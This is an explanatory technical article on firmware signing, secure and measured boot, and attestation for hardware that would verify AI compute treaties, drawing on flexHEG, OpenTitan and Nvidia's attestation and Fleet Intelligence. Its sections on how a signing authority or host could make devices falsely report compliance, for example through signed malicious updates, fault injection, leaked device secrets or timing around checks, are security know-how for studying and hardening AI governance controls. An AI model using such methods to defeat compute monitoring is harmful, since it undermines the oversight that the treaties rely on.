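# Firmware signing and reproducible builds for treaty verification hardware

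## What firmware signing controls in a verification device

Firmware signing attaches a cryptographic signature to a device's low-level code so that the device can refuse code that the right people have not approved. A reproducible build turns source code into a program in such a way that anyone who starts from the same source and tools gets the same file, byte for byte. Both are ordinary computer security tools. They matter for arms control because several recent proposals for international agreements on AI would put monitoring devices that run on firmware inside data centres.

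The host is the state or company whose data centre is under inspection, and it physically holds the verification device. The inspecting party is the state or body that relies on the device's reports. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have its parties accept continuous on-site verification that chips at declared sites are not used for large-scale training. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states could not verify compliance with rules about data-centre computing today but probably could after some years of serious work, partly by installing purpose-built verification hardware. The code in that hardware will need updates, because engineers will find bugs in it and methods of training AI will change. Somebody must therefore be able to replace the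 code, and whoever can do that can also change what the devices report.

### Firmware, hashes, signatures and attestation

Firmware is code stored on a device that runs before and beneath its other software. Other programs generally interact with the hardware only through the firmware. An AI accelerator (a specialised chip, usually a graphics processor, or GPU, that trains and runs large AI models) typically has several components with their own firmware (Petrie and Aarne, 2025, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*). Some of this firmware has broad access to the chip. Nvidia reportedly puts between 10 and 40 small processor cores on each of its GPUs, and some of those cores run a management processor that can access everything on the chip, including the memory controllers.

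A cryptographic hash is a short number of fixed length computed from a file. SHA-256, the function in Petrie and Aarne's sample code for firmware updates, gives 256 bits whether the file is one page or an entire operating system. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. A hash can therefore identify a file, but it doesn't describe what the file does. When the file is the code that a device has loaded, engineers call its hash a measurement.

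A digital signature depends on a pair of linked keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature over the hash of a file, and anyone with the public key can then check that the matching private key signed exactly that file. A device that accepts only signed firmware stores the public key of its signing authority, the person, company or group whose signature it requires. On consumer devices that is normally the manufacturer. A successful check proves that someone with the private key signed the firmware, but it is not evidence that the code does what its developers claim, or even that the signer read it.

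In attestation, the device uses its own private key to sign a report containing measurements of its code and sometimes its findings. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the usual arrangement for processors, in which a chain of certificates links the device's key to the chip manufacturer so that the reader can tell a real device from an imitation. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) adds that the report binds the running software to a particular piece of hardware. The reader learns what is running and where, without having to trust the software layers above the hardware. The reader also needs a reference value to compare with the measurement, which is the hash expected from an approved build. The report is less useful if the reference values are out of date or the reader has no reason to trust the manufacturer. Relying on the manufacturer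 is awkward for a treaty because the manufacturer is a company under some state's law.

The firmware signing key and the attestation key are different private keys, and the distinction is important. The signing authority holds the firmware signing key outside the device and uses it to authorize the code the device will accept. The attestation key is stored inside the device, which uses it to authenticate its reports.

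### The devices in question

Some proposals would use the security processors already on AI chips. This is the quickest route because, in principle, it needs only new firmware. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that Nvidia's H100 chip already has counters for floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used to measure the size of a training run. But Nvidia built those counters for debugging, and firmware can access them, so Ansari rates this approach the weakest against a determined adversary. This approach also leaves the signing key with the chip's designer.

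Other proposals put the monitor on the network. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) specifies a gateway on every link between a data centre and the outside world. The gateway hashes the traffic and passes only the hashes to the inspecting party, which can later demand that the host produce the matching data for checking in a secure facility. The design is distinctive because it tries to avoid using any processor that both sides must trust. The team has not built the device.

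The add-on processor lies between these. One detailed example is flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees). David "davidad" Dalrymple developed the original concept. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), an early memo, described its central capability as a "cryptographically certified firmware layer" that would check a chip's work against rules agreed by several parties. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne, Dalrymple and colleagues, 2025) expanded the idea into a three-part design study commissioned by ARIA, a British public research funder.

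FlexHEG has two components, a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure. The guarantee processor is a small, auditable, general-purpose processor that monitors the data and instructions going in and out of the AI chip, checks them against the rules and signs statements about the result. Designers could build it into the chip, plug it into a server, or use it to replace the network interface controller, which connects an accelerator to the rest of the cluster. The secure enclosure is a tamper-protected casing around the guarantee processor and the AI chip. If someone breaks in, the casing triggers a circuit that wipes the private key the device uses to sign its claims. Stricter versions also permanently disable the AI chip.

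Owners and states could set up such a device in two ways. It could be verification-only, meaning that it just reports, or it could enforce a ruleset, which is a machine-readable set of rules. An enforcing device might, for example, block the training of a model above a certain size unless the model passes safety checks.

Almost all of this is still only proposed. Petrie and Aarne mention one existing prototype, which takes high-resolution power measurements. The 2024 memo expressed hope for compelling prototypes by the end of 2025, but in April 2026 Ansari still classed on-chip metering of computation as "requires R&D", meaning plausible but without a working prototype. Ansari also cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would then take four more years for enough chips to have the feature. No public source describes AI chips for which states that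 distrust each other share the power to sign firmware.

### A false report with valid signatures

Suppose an agreement forbids any training run above 10^26 FLOP, and guarantee processors count the operations. Petrie and Aarne sketch how this could work across many chips. Each guarantee processor starts a new session with its own identifier and a counter at zero, and adds up its own accelerator's operations. When one accelerator sends data to another, the sender's whole log goes with it. The receiving processor adds any sources missing from its own log and keeps the higher count for those already there.

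Keeping a separate entry for each source prevents double counting. If one chip does 2,000 operations and passes the result to a second, which does 1,000 more and passes it back, a single running total on the first chip would reach 5,000 instead of the correct 3,000. At the end, the device adds up the entries and compares the sum with the limit. Petrie and colleagues would then have it sign only the conclusion that the run used less than the agreed amount, to keep the host's methods private.

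Suppose the host trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, a fifth over the limit. With the firmware that everyone reviewed, the comparison would fail and the device would sign no certificate. But before the run, the signing authority issued a new version, identical except that it certifies the run as compliant whatever the log contains. Each device checked the update's signature, found it valid and installed it.

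The false report then passes all of the inspecting party's checks. The certificate chain leads to the real manufacturer, and the device's signature is valid. The measurement differs from last month's, as expected after an update, and matches the reference value that the signing authority published with the new version.

The enclosure did not help, because the update came in through the normal update route and nobody opened the device. The scheme's privacy makes cheating harder to detect, since the inspecting party never sees the logs and so cannot redo the calculation. It might still become suspicious for other reasons. Petrie and Aarne recommend using several independent sources of data, such as power use and network traffic, because a cheat would have to falsify all of them. That helps only if the sources do not all pass through the same altered firmware. Within the cryptography itself,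 the remaining safeguard is for someone the inspecting party trusts to read the new source code and confirm that the file the authority signed was built from it.

### Two opposed fears

Cankaya and colleagues require that the host be unable to hide significant amounts of information from the monitor, and that the inspecting party be unable to use the monitor to extract the host's secrets. Harack and colleagues call the underlying problem the transparency-security tradeoff, in which states believe that the openness needed to prove compliance makes them less secure.

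The inspecting party fears that the host, which has possession of the device, possibly for years, will alter it. Petrie and Aarne think that a state could probably defeat the best enclosures now available, though they find the cost per device hard to estimate. That cost matters because an attacker who works on hardware has to open devices one at a time, risking detection by inspectors with each broken casing, whereas an attacker who can sign firmware can change every device that installs a single update.

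The host, for its part, fears that the device will leak its secrets or be used to shut down its chips. A guarantee processor sits between the accelerator and the outside world and has to see nearly everything, so the weights of a valuable model may pass through it. Only its firmware limits it to signing a single statement about a computing limit, and different firmware could send out more. Shutting down the chips requires no malicious code. Under the basic scheme for enforced rules in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), each firmware version expires after a set time, for example three months, and a device without a newer version locks down. Anyone whose signature the update needs could disable the chips by declining to sign. The same study considers a state that has secretly freed its own chips from the rules and then refuses to sign updates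 for everyone else's.

Its proposed remedies include letting some fraction of the approvers (the parties whose keys authorise updates) extend the current version's life. Petrie and colleagues would also separate the circuits that destroy a chip after tampering from the guarantee processor, so that firmware could not trigger them and nobody could set them off remotely.

A verification-only device should worry the host less, and Petrie and colleagues argue that such devices would give states no coercive power that they did not already have. That is true of the device as first configured, but whether it stays true depends on the hardware. In the design where all data for the accelerator must pass through the guarantee processor, Petrie and Aarne say that the processor could monitor the flow, control it, or both. On such a device, "verification-only" describes the current firmware, and a later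 version could begin to block traffic. A host that is free to refuse updates can defend itself against this, but the inspecting party may then have to rely on devices with known bugs.

If the host holds the only signing key, it can sign firmware that always reports compliance. If the inspecting party holds the key instead, that party can sign firmware that copies the host's data or stops its chips. The manufacturer could keep the key, as with consumer devices, but a government may be able to compel a company on its territory to sign firmware for it. A thief who copies the manufacturer's key could also sign firmware, and such thefts have already happened to makers of ordinary computers. Petrie and Aarne propose that the device accept an update only if several parties have signed it.

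### Four questions to ask of any device

A reader who meets a proposal for verification hardware, or a government's claim to have built some, needs answers to four questions.

1. Who may sign new firmware? In flexHEG this is a setting, and Petrie and colleagues allow for anything from the chip's owner alone to a quorum of states.
2. What did they sign? Reviewers read source code, whereas a signature covers the hash of a binary file, so somebody has to show that the two correspond.
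3. Is that code what the device is running? Attestation addresses this, provided that the device measures its code correctly from the moment it starts, and that nobody has extracted its key or replaced its hardware.
4. Who may change the rules? A new limit on training could arrive as a small file of parameters or as a complete new firmware version, and Petrie and Aarne suggest that the two might need different numbers of signatures.

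Petrie and Aarne would let an update change how the device accepts future updates, including who can approve them. Unless some part of the code cannot be changed, the list of signers that a state examined when it joined an agreement is reliable only until the next update.

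## Secure boot and measured boot

Code on a device has to check any new firmware, and something has to check that code. Designers end this regress by building the first program into the chip at the factory, so ordinary updates cannot change it. The device can then use secure boot, measured boot, or both. In secure boot, each stage checks the signature on the next stage and runs it only if the signature is valid. In measured boot, each stage hashes the next one, and the device keeps a record of the hashes that someone outside can read.

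OpenTitan, an open-source design for a root of trust, is a useful example because its specification is public. A root of trust is the small component on which the rest of a machine's security depends. Ansari notes that Petrie and colleagues recommend OpenTitan, or a similar design called Caliptra, for flexHEG's guarantee processor. According to Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026), Nuvoton is producing the first OpenTitan chip, Chromebooks containing it are already on sale, and Google expects to deploy it in its data centres later in 2026.

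### Secure boot in OpenTitan

OpenTitan's *Secure Boot* divides the start-up code between two signers. The Silicon Creator is the organisation that set up the chip at the factory, and it stays the same for the life of the device. The Silicon Owner is whoever controls the device now, and this can change.

When the chip powers on, the hardware lets only one program run, the ROM, which is stored in read-only memory. The ROM's main purpose is to check a second program, ROM_EXT, which the Silicon Creator can update.

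1. The ROM reads the manifest, a header on the ROM_EXT image that contains its signatures and public keys. The chip has room for two ROM_EXT images. The ROM tries the one with the higher security version first and falls back on the other if the check fails.
2. The ROM looks for the manifest's public keys among those that the Silicon Creator wrote into one-time-programmable memory at the factory. If it finds no match, or finds a test key on a production device, the boot fails.
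3. The ROM reads certain facts from the hardware, such as the device's identifier, joins them to the image and computes a SHA-256 hash of the whole.
4. The ROM checks the signatures against that hash.
5. If they are valid, the ROM makes the memory that holds ROM_EXT executable and jumps to it.

The signature check relies on the keys stored in the chip because the public key in the manifest proves nothing by itself. As OpenTitan's *Mask ROM Signature Verification Module* points out, an attacker can easily sign an image with an arbitrary key.

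Adding facts about the device to the hash lets the signer restrict a signature to particular chips, which helps keep debugging firmware inside a laboratory. On a treaty device, it would also let a signing authority make firmware that runs at only one site, and an inspecting party that sampled devices elsewhere would never see it.

ROM_EXT then checks the next program, a bootloader called BL0, in much the same way, using the Silicon Owner's keys. It also refuses any BL0 below a stored minimum version number. Before handing over control, it locks the Silicon Creator's memory against writing. OpenTitan's guarantee ends when BL0 starts, so the owner decides whether BL0 checks the operating system that runs next.

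This arrangement gives the Silicon Creator power over the owner. ROM_EXT checks the owner's signature, so the creator could remove the check by signing a ROM_EXT that omits it. If several states jointly held the owner's keys for a guarantee processor and a chip company was the Silicon Creator, the company could still replace the layer underneath the states' code. To prevent this, the states would need a say over the creator's keys, or a chip on which nobody could update ROM_EXT. Commercial pressure works against shared control. Google presents ownership transfer as a way to "move away from co-signing", so that each owner has full control of its own update schedule.

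Even the ROM may not be completely fixed. OpenTitan's *Boot, ROM execution and Patching* describes a way to patch it, mainly at the factory, with patching in the field as a backup for rare, critical bugs. Inspectors would need to know whether a particular chip has this feature and who can authorise a patch.

The chip has several key slots so that the maker can mark a stolen creator key as invalid on devices it produces later. OpenTitan acknowledges that this does not protect devices made before anyone knew about the theft.

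### The record in measured boot

Measured boot starts from the same kind of fixed code as secure boot, but the device keeps booting even if a stage is unexpected. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (D'Onghia and Lioy, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which each component hashes the next before passing control to it, and the device stores the hash in a protected place. On most computers that place is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component with a small set of special registers.

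A start-up may involve more components than the TPM has registers. The TPM therefore combines each new measurement with the register's old value, an operation known as extending the register:

R_new = H(R_old ‖ H(next stage))

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ joins two strings end to end. Software can extend the register but cannot set it to a value of its choice. Because the hash is one-way, nobody can remove a measurement afterwards, as Arthur and Challener explain in *Platform Configuration Registers*.

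For three stages A, B and C, starting with a register full of zeros, the device computes:

R₁ = H(0 ‖ H(A))

R₂ = H(R₁ ‖ H(B))

R₃ = H(R₂ ‖ H(C))

Real hashes are too long to follow by eye, so the example below uses simple arithmetic instead. Each measurement is a number of up to three digits. Extending the register means multiplying the old value by 7, adding the new measurement and keeping the last three digits. The measurements of A, B and C are 412, 87 and 655. In the right-hand column, somebody has altered B, so its measurement is 530.

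| Register | Expected code | B altered |
|---|---|---|
| After A | 412 | 412 |
| After B | 971 | 414 |
| After C | 452 | 553 |

C is identical in both columns, but the final values differ because each depends on all the measurements before it. The altered B could record a false measurement for C, but it could not remove its own measurement, which A recorded before B ran.

With this simple arithmetic, B could restore the register to 971 by adding an extra measurement of 73, because 7 × 414 + 73 = 2,971, which is stored as 971. SHA-256 prevents this because nobody knows a practical way to find an input that takes the register to a chosen value.

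To read the register remotely, the inspecting party sends the device a fresh random number. The device signs the register's value together with that number, which stops a host from replaying a report saved before the code changed.

### Building the measurement into a key

Many small devices have no TPM. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a standard from an industry body called the Trusted Computing Group, gives them another way to tie their reports to their code. Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) begins with a unique device secret (UDS), a random value that the manufacturer puts into each chip. After a reset, only the DICE code can read the UDS. It hashes the first code that will run after it, which the standard calls first measured code (FMC), and combines the two in one of these ways:

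CDI = H(UDS ‖ H(FMC))

CDI = HMAC(UDS, H(FMC))

The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) combines the unique device secret (UDS) with a measurement of the next code to run, preferably using HMAC, a keyed hash that protects the UDS better than a plain hash does. The result is the compound device identifier (CDI). DICE then blocks access to the UDS, erases any traces of it from memory, and passes the CDI to the measured code, which can use it to generate its own signing key.

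If someone alters the FMC, the device computes a different CDI. The altered code still runs, but it cannot obtain the old version's CDI or sign with the old version's key.

According to OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys*, the chip first mixes its factory secret with a hash of the ROM, its debugging state and a hash of its one-time-programmable settings. It then mixes in the measurement of ROM_EXT, followed by the measurements of BL0 and the owner's configuration. Each stage's key signs the next stage's certificate, so an outsider can follow the certificates from the factory to the code now running.

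The chip derives a second set of keys to protect stored data. OpenTitan designed these to stay the same across approved updates so that the data remains readable. Because these storage keys would not reveal an update, an inspecting party has to insist on reports signed with the attestation keys.

The DICE standard allows manufacturers to update the DICE code itself, and the CDI does not reflect those updates. The Trusted Computing Group accepts that users must trust the update process. For a treaty device, the version of the standard in which nobody can change the DICE code after manufacture would be much better.

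The unique device secret (UDS) is a more serious weakness because the manufacturer or the owner may know it, depending on how the manufacturer provisions the chip. Anyone who knows the UDS and has a copy of the approved code can compute the correct compound device identifier (CDI) on an ordinary computer. They could then sign convincing reports in the name of a device that is running different code. The parties would therefore have to examine how the factory creates these secrets and whether it keeps copies.

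### A malicious update with a valid signature

Secure boot enforces the signer's choice even if the signer is dishonest, so it accepts the signing authority's malicious update described earlier, which certifies an oversized training run as compliant. It protects the device against people who do not have the key. It also gives the inspecting party very little evidence, because the check happens inside the device, where that party cannot see it.

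Measured boot also lets the update run. The update changes the register value, or the signing key on a DICE device, but so does every other update. The inspecting party's conclusion therefore depends on where it got its reference value. The table covers each mechanism separately.

| Code on the device | Secure boot | Measured boot with the signer's reference value | Measured boot with the inspecting party's own reference value |
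|---|---|---|---|
| Version that everyone reviewed | Starts | Match | Match |
| Version altered by the host, without a valid signature | Refuses to start | Mismatch | Mismatch |
| Version altered by the signing authority, with a valid signature | Starts | Match | Mismatch |

To compute its own value, the inspecting party needs the source code and a build process that produces exactly the same file as the signer's. If the malicious change is in the published source, the inspecting party's value will match too, and only a careful reading of the source would reveal the change. If the signer publishes no source, the inspecting party has no independent value and should treat the device's reports as unverified.

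Detection also comes after installation. That is acceptable for an inspecting party worried about false reports, because it can reject everything the device has signed since the update. But if the update copies model weights out of the data centre or shuts down its chips, a mismatch in the next report comes too late for the host. The host needs to check the code before it lets the device install it.

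### Who supplies the reference values for Nvidia's GPUs

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, divides attestation into several roles, described in *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026). The attester produces the evidence. An endorser vouches for the device, and a reference value provider supplies the expected measurements. A verifier compares the evidence with those measurements, and a relying party acts on the result.

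Nvidia fills most of these roles for its own GPUs. Gu, Valdez and colleagues worked out how the H100's attestation operates in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025). Because Nvidia keeps most of the relevant code closed, they relied partly on intercepting messages between the chip and its software. The Foundation Security Processor, a small processor on the GPU, starts from its own ROM and checks Nvidia's signature on the firmware of a second processor, which manages the GPU. The GPU derives its attestation key from measurements of its firmware and a secret in its fuses, much as DICE does. It then signs a report containing 64 measurement records.

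The verifier checks the GPU's certificates up to Nvidia's root certificate and asks an Nvidia server whether Nvidia has revoked any of them. It then reads from the report the version numbers of the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the graphics card. It uses these to download files of expected values from Nvidia, checks Nvidia's signatures on the files, and compares the values with the report. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes the same download from Nvidia's service.

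Nvidia generates the values as part of its driver and VBIOS builds. Nvidia's *Introduction* to the service presents the central store as an advantage because customers don't need to keep their own, and the values stay outside infrastructure that an attacker may have compromised. This makes sense for a company that rents GPUs from a cloud provider and worries about the provider, but it doesn't help a state that distrusts Nvidia or the US government, because Nvidia signs the firmware, certifies the GPU and publishes the hash that the firmware should have.

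According to Nvidia's *Architecture Overview*, users can have Nvidia's cloud service compare a GPU's measurements with reference values, or they can run a verifier themselves. With a local verifier, Nvidia no longer makes the comparison but still supplies the reference values. Using another company's service does not necessarily remove this dependence, since Intel's attestation service still relies on Nvidia's service to check the GPU against Nvidia's values.

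The relying party also has to trust the verifier's code, a related problem that Sadri Sinaki and colleagues address. Their system runs the checking code in a sandbox and includes the code's hash in the signed result, so the relying party can decide whether to accept that code. They demonstrated it on attestation from AMD and Intel processors. It would let states agree on one program for checking reports, but they would still need independent reference values.

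Nvidia's reference values are at least easy to obtain. An IETF wiki page describes a public interface that lists the files for each version of the GPU driver, VBIOS, network card firmware and switch firmware. Outsiders cannot easily recompute the values, however. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a post on Nvidia's developer forum, a user reported compiling and loading a modified kernel driver, the part of the driver that runs inside the operating system, and finding that it still passed the check. The reply explained that the "driver" measurement covers the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, and that GPU attestation does not check the kernel driver directly. The reply did not address the user's other question, whether anyone could reproduce the measurements without querying a GPU.

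Access to Nvidia's firmware source would solve only part of the problem. Nvidia's measurements also cover hardware settings and the state of the GPU while it is running, which nobody can compute from source code. An inspecting party would have to get those values from Nvidia or by examining GPUs that it trusted.

Measurements can also change for innocent reasons. According to an Nvidia advisory, some GPUs failed attestation because a repair had permanently disabled faulty memory channels, which changed the measurements, and older drivers did not recognise the change as legitimate. An inspecting party that finds a mismatch therefore cannot assume tampering, and a host that had tampered with a GPU could blame a repair. The parties would need repair records that the host could not write alone.

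Nvidia's service also collects the IP addresses of its users and the unique identities of their GPUs. A state that used it to check its own data centres could give a foreign company a partial inventory of its chips. The flexHEG design avoids some of these problems for the guarantee processor, because its designers want that component to be open source, but the proprietary accelerator next to it still has them.

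### Physical attacks and code that loads later

Secure boot assumes that the chip carries out the signature check correctly. A host with physical possession can try to disturb the chip's electronics during the check, and an unprotected chip may then accept firmware with no valid signature. Petrie and Aarne call this the most common kind of physical attack on secure boot. If the device also measures its code, the record should still show the unexpected firmware, unless the attacker also interferes with the measurement.

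Engineers can make such attacks harder. Fraunhofer AISEC, a German security research institute, tested OpenTitan chips, assuming attackers with physical access and advanced equipment. Its *OpenTitan Silicon Evaluation* reports that the work covered fault attacks and attempts to extract keys, and that the test tools are public so that others can repeat the experiments. It does not estimate how much a successful attack would cost, the figure a treaty negotiator would most want. Secure boot depends on checking signatures, and the institute says researchers had studied in depth the faults that occur when signatures are produced, but until its own recent work had not systematically studied faults in checking them combined with specially crafted signatures.

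Nvidia's current protections were not designed for a host willing to take chips apart. Gu and colleagues place sophisticated physical attacks, such as removing a chip's packaging to probe it, outside the threat model for Nvidia's confidential computing. They consider such attacks difficult and likely to destroy the chip, but a state with thousands of GPUs could accept losing some of them.

The other gap is that a measurement covers code only as it was when the device loaded it. If an attacker exploits a bug in approved firmware while it is running, the hash stays the same. D'Onghia and Lioy describe Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture, which can also measure files the system opens later, but only if it is configured to cover them. A guarantee processor would have the same problem with its ruleset if the rules arrived as a separate file after start-up. The firmware would need to hash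 that file into its reports, or two devices with identical measurements could enforce different limits.

### Quantum-resistant signatures

Most devices check firmware with RSA or elliptic-curve signatures. A sufficiently large quantum computer could calculate the private key from the public key, and the computer's owner could then sign firmware for every device that accepts that key. Boot code is especially exposed because it must last as long as the device, and engineers may be unable to replace a key or signature algorithm fixed at the factory. D'Onghia and Lioy note that the US National Security Agency has made firmware signing a priority in its move to quantum-resistant cryptography.

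Among the main replacements, ML-DSA relies on hard problems about mathematical lattices and has signatures of about 2,400 to 4,600 bytes. SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions, which cryptographers understand better, but its signatures range from about 7,900 to 49,900 bytes. LMS and XMSS also rely on hash functions and have smaller signatures than SLH-DSA, but the signer must keep an exact record of which parts of the private key it has used, because reusing a part breaks the security. D'Onghia and Lioy prefer hash-based signatures for secure boot and point out that the signer keeps the record for LMS and XMSS, so it does not complicate the device. It could complicate a treaty, however, if several states had to keep the record together.

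OpenTitan has changed its boot signature scheme more than once. An older version of its *Secure Boot* specification used RSA alone. For Earl Grey, the chip design now in Chromebooks, *Mask ROM Signature Verification Module* specifies an elliptic-curve signature together with SLH-DSA. The current version of *Secure Boot*, also for Earl Grey, pairs the elliptic-curve signature with ML-DSA. Google lists SLH-DSA as a feature of the chip it is shipping and ML-DSA as a feature of the second generation, which is in development, so the specification seems to have moved ahead of the chips. An inspector would need the version of the specification that matches the chip.

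If both signatures are required, a forger has to break both algorithms. In the current specification, though, a setting in one-time-programmable memory can turn off the ML-DSA check. The hash of those settings goes into OpenTitan's attestation keys, so an inspecting party that knew the correct settings could detect the change.

Caliptra is a root-of-trust block that manufacturers can build into data-centre chips, which makes it closer to the hardware a treaty would cover. lowRISC, the non-profit that maintains OpenTitan, reports that Caliptra reuses some of OpenTitan's components.

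Measured boot needs less change, because quantum computers weaken hash functions much less than they weaken today's signatures. D'Onghia and Lioy recommend moving to longer hashes, such as SHA-384 or SHA-512. But attestation reports still need a signature, and Google lists quantum-resistant attestation as a feature of OpenTitan's second generation. An attacker with a large quantum computer might be unable to install forged firmware on a first-generation chip but still be able to forge the chip's report of what it was running.

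## How a single signer has failed

An attacker does not need to break a signature scheme if the signer releases the bad code itself. In March 2021 Nvidia accidentally released code that removed a limit it had built into one of its graphics cards. The card was a consumer product and no state relied on it, so the case is only an analogy for treaty hardware. But Nvidia's position was much like that of a sole signing authority in a verification scheme. It had restricted what its customers could compute, wanted the restriction to hold, and released the code that enforced it.

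### The driver that removed Nvidia's own limit

People could then earn money by "mining" the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which meant computing enormous numbers of hashes. Graphics cards did this well, and Nvidia wanted to keep miners from buying the cards meant for gamers. Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again* dates the mining limiter on the RTX 3060 to late February 2021. A few weeks later, PC Gamer's *Nvidia pulls dev driver that bypasses mining limiter* recalled that Nvidia had described the protection as a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's BIOS, or VBIOS. The driver is the program through which the operating system controls the card.

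In mid-March Nvidia published driver 470.05, a test version for software developers. It was meant for uses unrelated to mining, such as running CUDA, Nvidia's system for general computing on graphics chips, in the Linux environment inside Windows. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* explains that the driver lacked the complete throttling code. Two hardware news sites found that their cards mined at full speed with it. TechRadar's *Did Nvidia just unlock RTX 3060 cryptomining by mistake?* reports that owners apparently did not have to modify the driver. An Nvidia spokesman told TechRadar that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development", which removed the limiter in some configurations.

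Nvidia took the driver off its website but could not recall the copies people had already downloaded. It released a fix about two months later. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* (2021) reports that cards shipped from mid-May 2021 required driver 466.27 or later, which ruled out the faulty one. Cards sold in the preceding two and a half months had no such requirement, so anyone who owned one and had kept the faulty driver could presumably go on mining.

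Driver 466.27 is newer than driver 470.05 despite its lower number, because Nvidia develops several series of drivers in parallel. A card that rejected only numbers below 466.27 would therefore have accepted the faulty 470.05 driver. A treaty device would need a security counter that increases with each fix, independent of the version number.

A second signer would probably have caught the mistake, but only by running its own tests on the driver instead of relying on Nvidia's results. The fault was easy to find once somebody ran a mining program. But approvers might have agreed in advance to leave developer versions to Nvidia, since these look harmless and engineers release them often. To prevent this, the device would have to apply the same rule to every version, including test code.

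OpenTitan's device-specific signatures, described earlier, offer another protection that needs no second signer. If Nvidia had signed its internal code to run only on its laboratory cards, customers' cards could have refused it even after somebody published it by mistake.

### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia is now in a similar position with a tool that the US government intends to use for export control. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require some foreign cloud providers to run Fleet Intelligence, its service for monitoring GPUs. The requirement applies to "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out computing power for AI. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the tool verifies which chips a provider has and where they are, for audits by the US Commerce Department. Nvidia says the tool already covers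 more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

When Nvidia described the service in December 2025, it was an opt-in product that customers would install to monitor power use, temperature and faults. Less than a year later, Nvidia made it a condition of doing business for some of them. Nvidia did not need a firmware update to make that change, so a rule about who may sign firmware would not have prevented it.

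Fleet Intelligence has an agent, a small program that runs on the customer's server and sends readings to an Nvidia cloud service. The agent checks integrity using the GPU attestation described earlier, and Nvidia's own service evaluates the measurements and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand, as Nvidia explained when it made Fleet Intelligence generally available in May 2026.

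Nvidia has published the agent's source code, and a customer can have the agent write sample output locally to see what it collects. This should reassure a cloud provider worried about what data leaves its building. Nvidia says the agent only reads data and cannot change a GPU's configuration. But publishing the agent does little for an inspecting party, because Nvidia still controls both the GPU firmware that produces the measurements and the service that checks them. Without signing any new code, Nvidia could report a pass for a GPU that had failed.

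Because the checks are daily, a GPU could also start with different firmware after one check and return to the approved version before the next. A provider without Nvidia's key would have to defeat secure boot to do this, but Nvidia would not. Nothing suggests that Nvidia has done so. For a treaty, though, the inspecting party would want to choose when each check happens and to send the device its own random number.

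The service monitors Hopper-generation GPUs, including the H100, but offers attestation only on the two newer generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. A provider with only H100s could satisfy a requirement to run the service without any cryptographic check of its GPUs' firmware. Nvidia's figure of 100,000 covers all monitored GPUs, whether or not they support attestation.

It is unclear how the tool will establish location during an audit. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Nvidia did not say when the requirement will start or how location will be verified. Nvidia also disclosed no enforcement procedure or penalties, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

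Nvidia plans to keep visiting customers' sites after delivery to see whether the chips are still there, a check that does not depend on firmware. A reseller with customers in Malaysia told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that his company would gladly adopt the tool if promising to do so helped it win approval for GPUs. Export rules can evidently make companies accept monitoring they did not ask for, but the reseller's customers have no say over the monitor's code.

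Nvidia also has a commercial interest in the results, since evidence of smuggling could lead to tighter limits on its sales. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* contrasts this with press investigations that found vendors openly selling controlled H100s in Shenzhen and about $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reaching China over three months. Huang may have believed what he said, but an inspecting party would prefer a source with less at stake.

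### China's question about back doors

The best-known method of checking a chip's location measures how long the chip takes to answer a message. A server at a known place sends a request, and the chip returns a reply signed with its own key. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signals covered at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. For a server in Kuala Lumpur, that would rule out mainland China. The host can delay the reply but cannot speed it up, unless it has extracted the chip's key and put it in a device closer to the server.

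TRT World, citing an Nvidia official, reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had privately demonstrated a feature of this kind, which measured delays to servers that Nvidia runs. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, have estimated that the firmware update needed for location checks might cost less than $1 million to roll out. The institute estimates that the checks would also need 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total.

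China's cyberspace regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether such features could serve as back doors, giving the United States hidden access to Chinese systems. Nvidia denies that its GPUs contain back doors, kill switches or hardware tracking. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that hard-coded controls with a single point of failure are always a bad idea, and compared them to the Clipper Chip, a failed US government scheme of the 1990s for encryption with built-in official access (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*).

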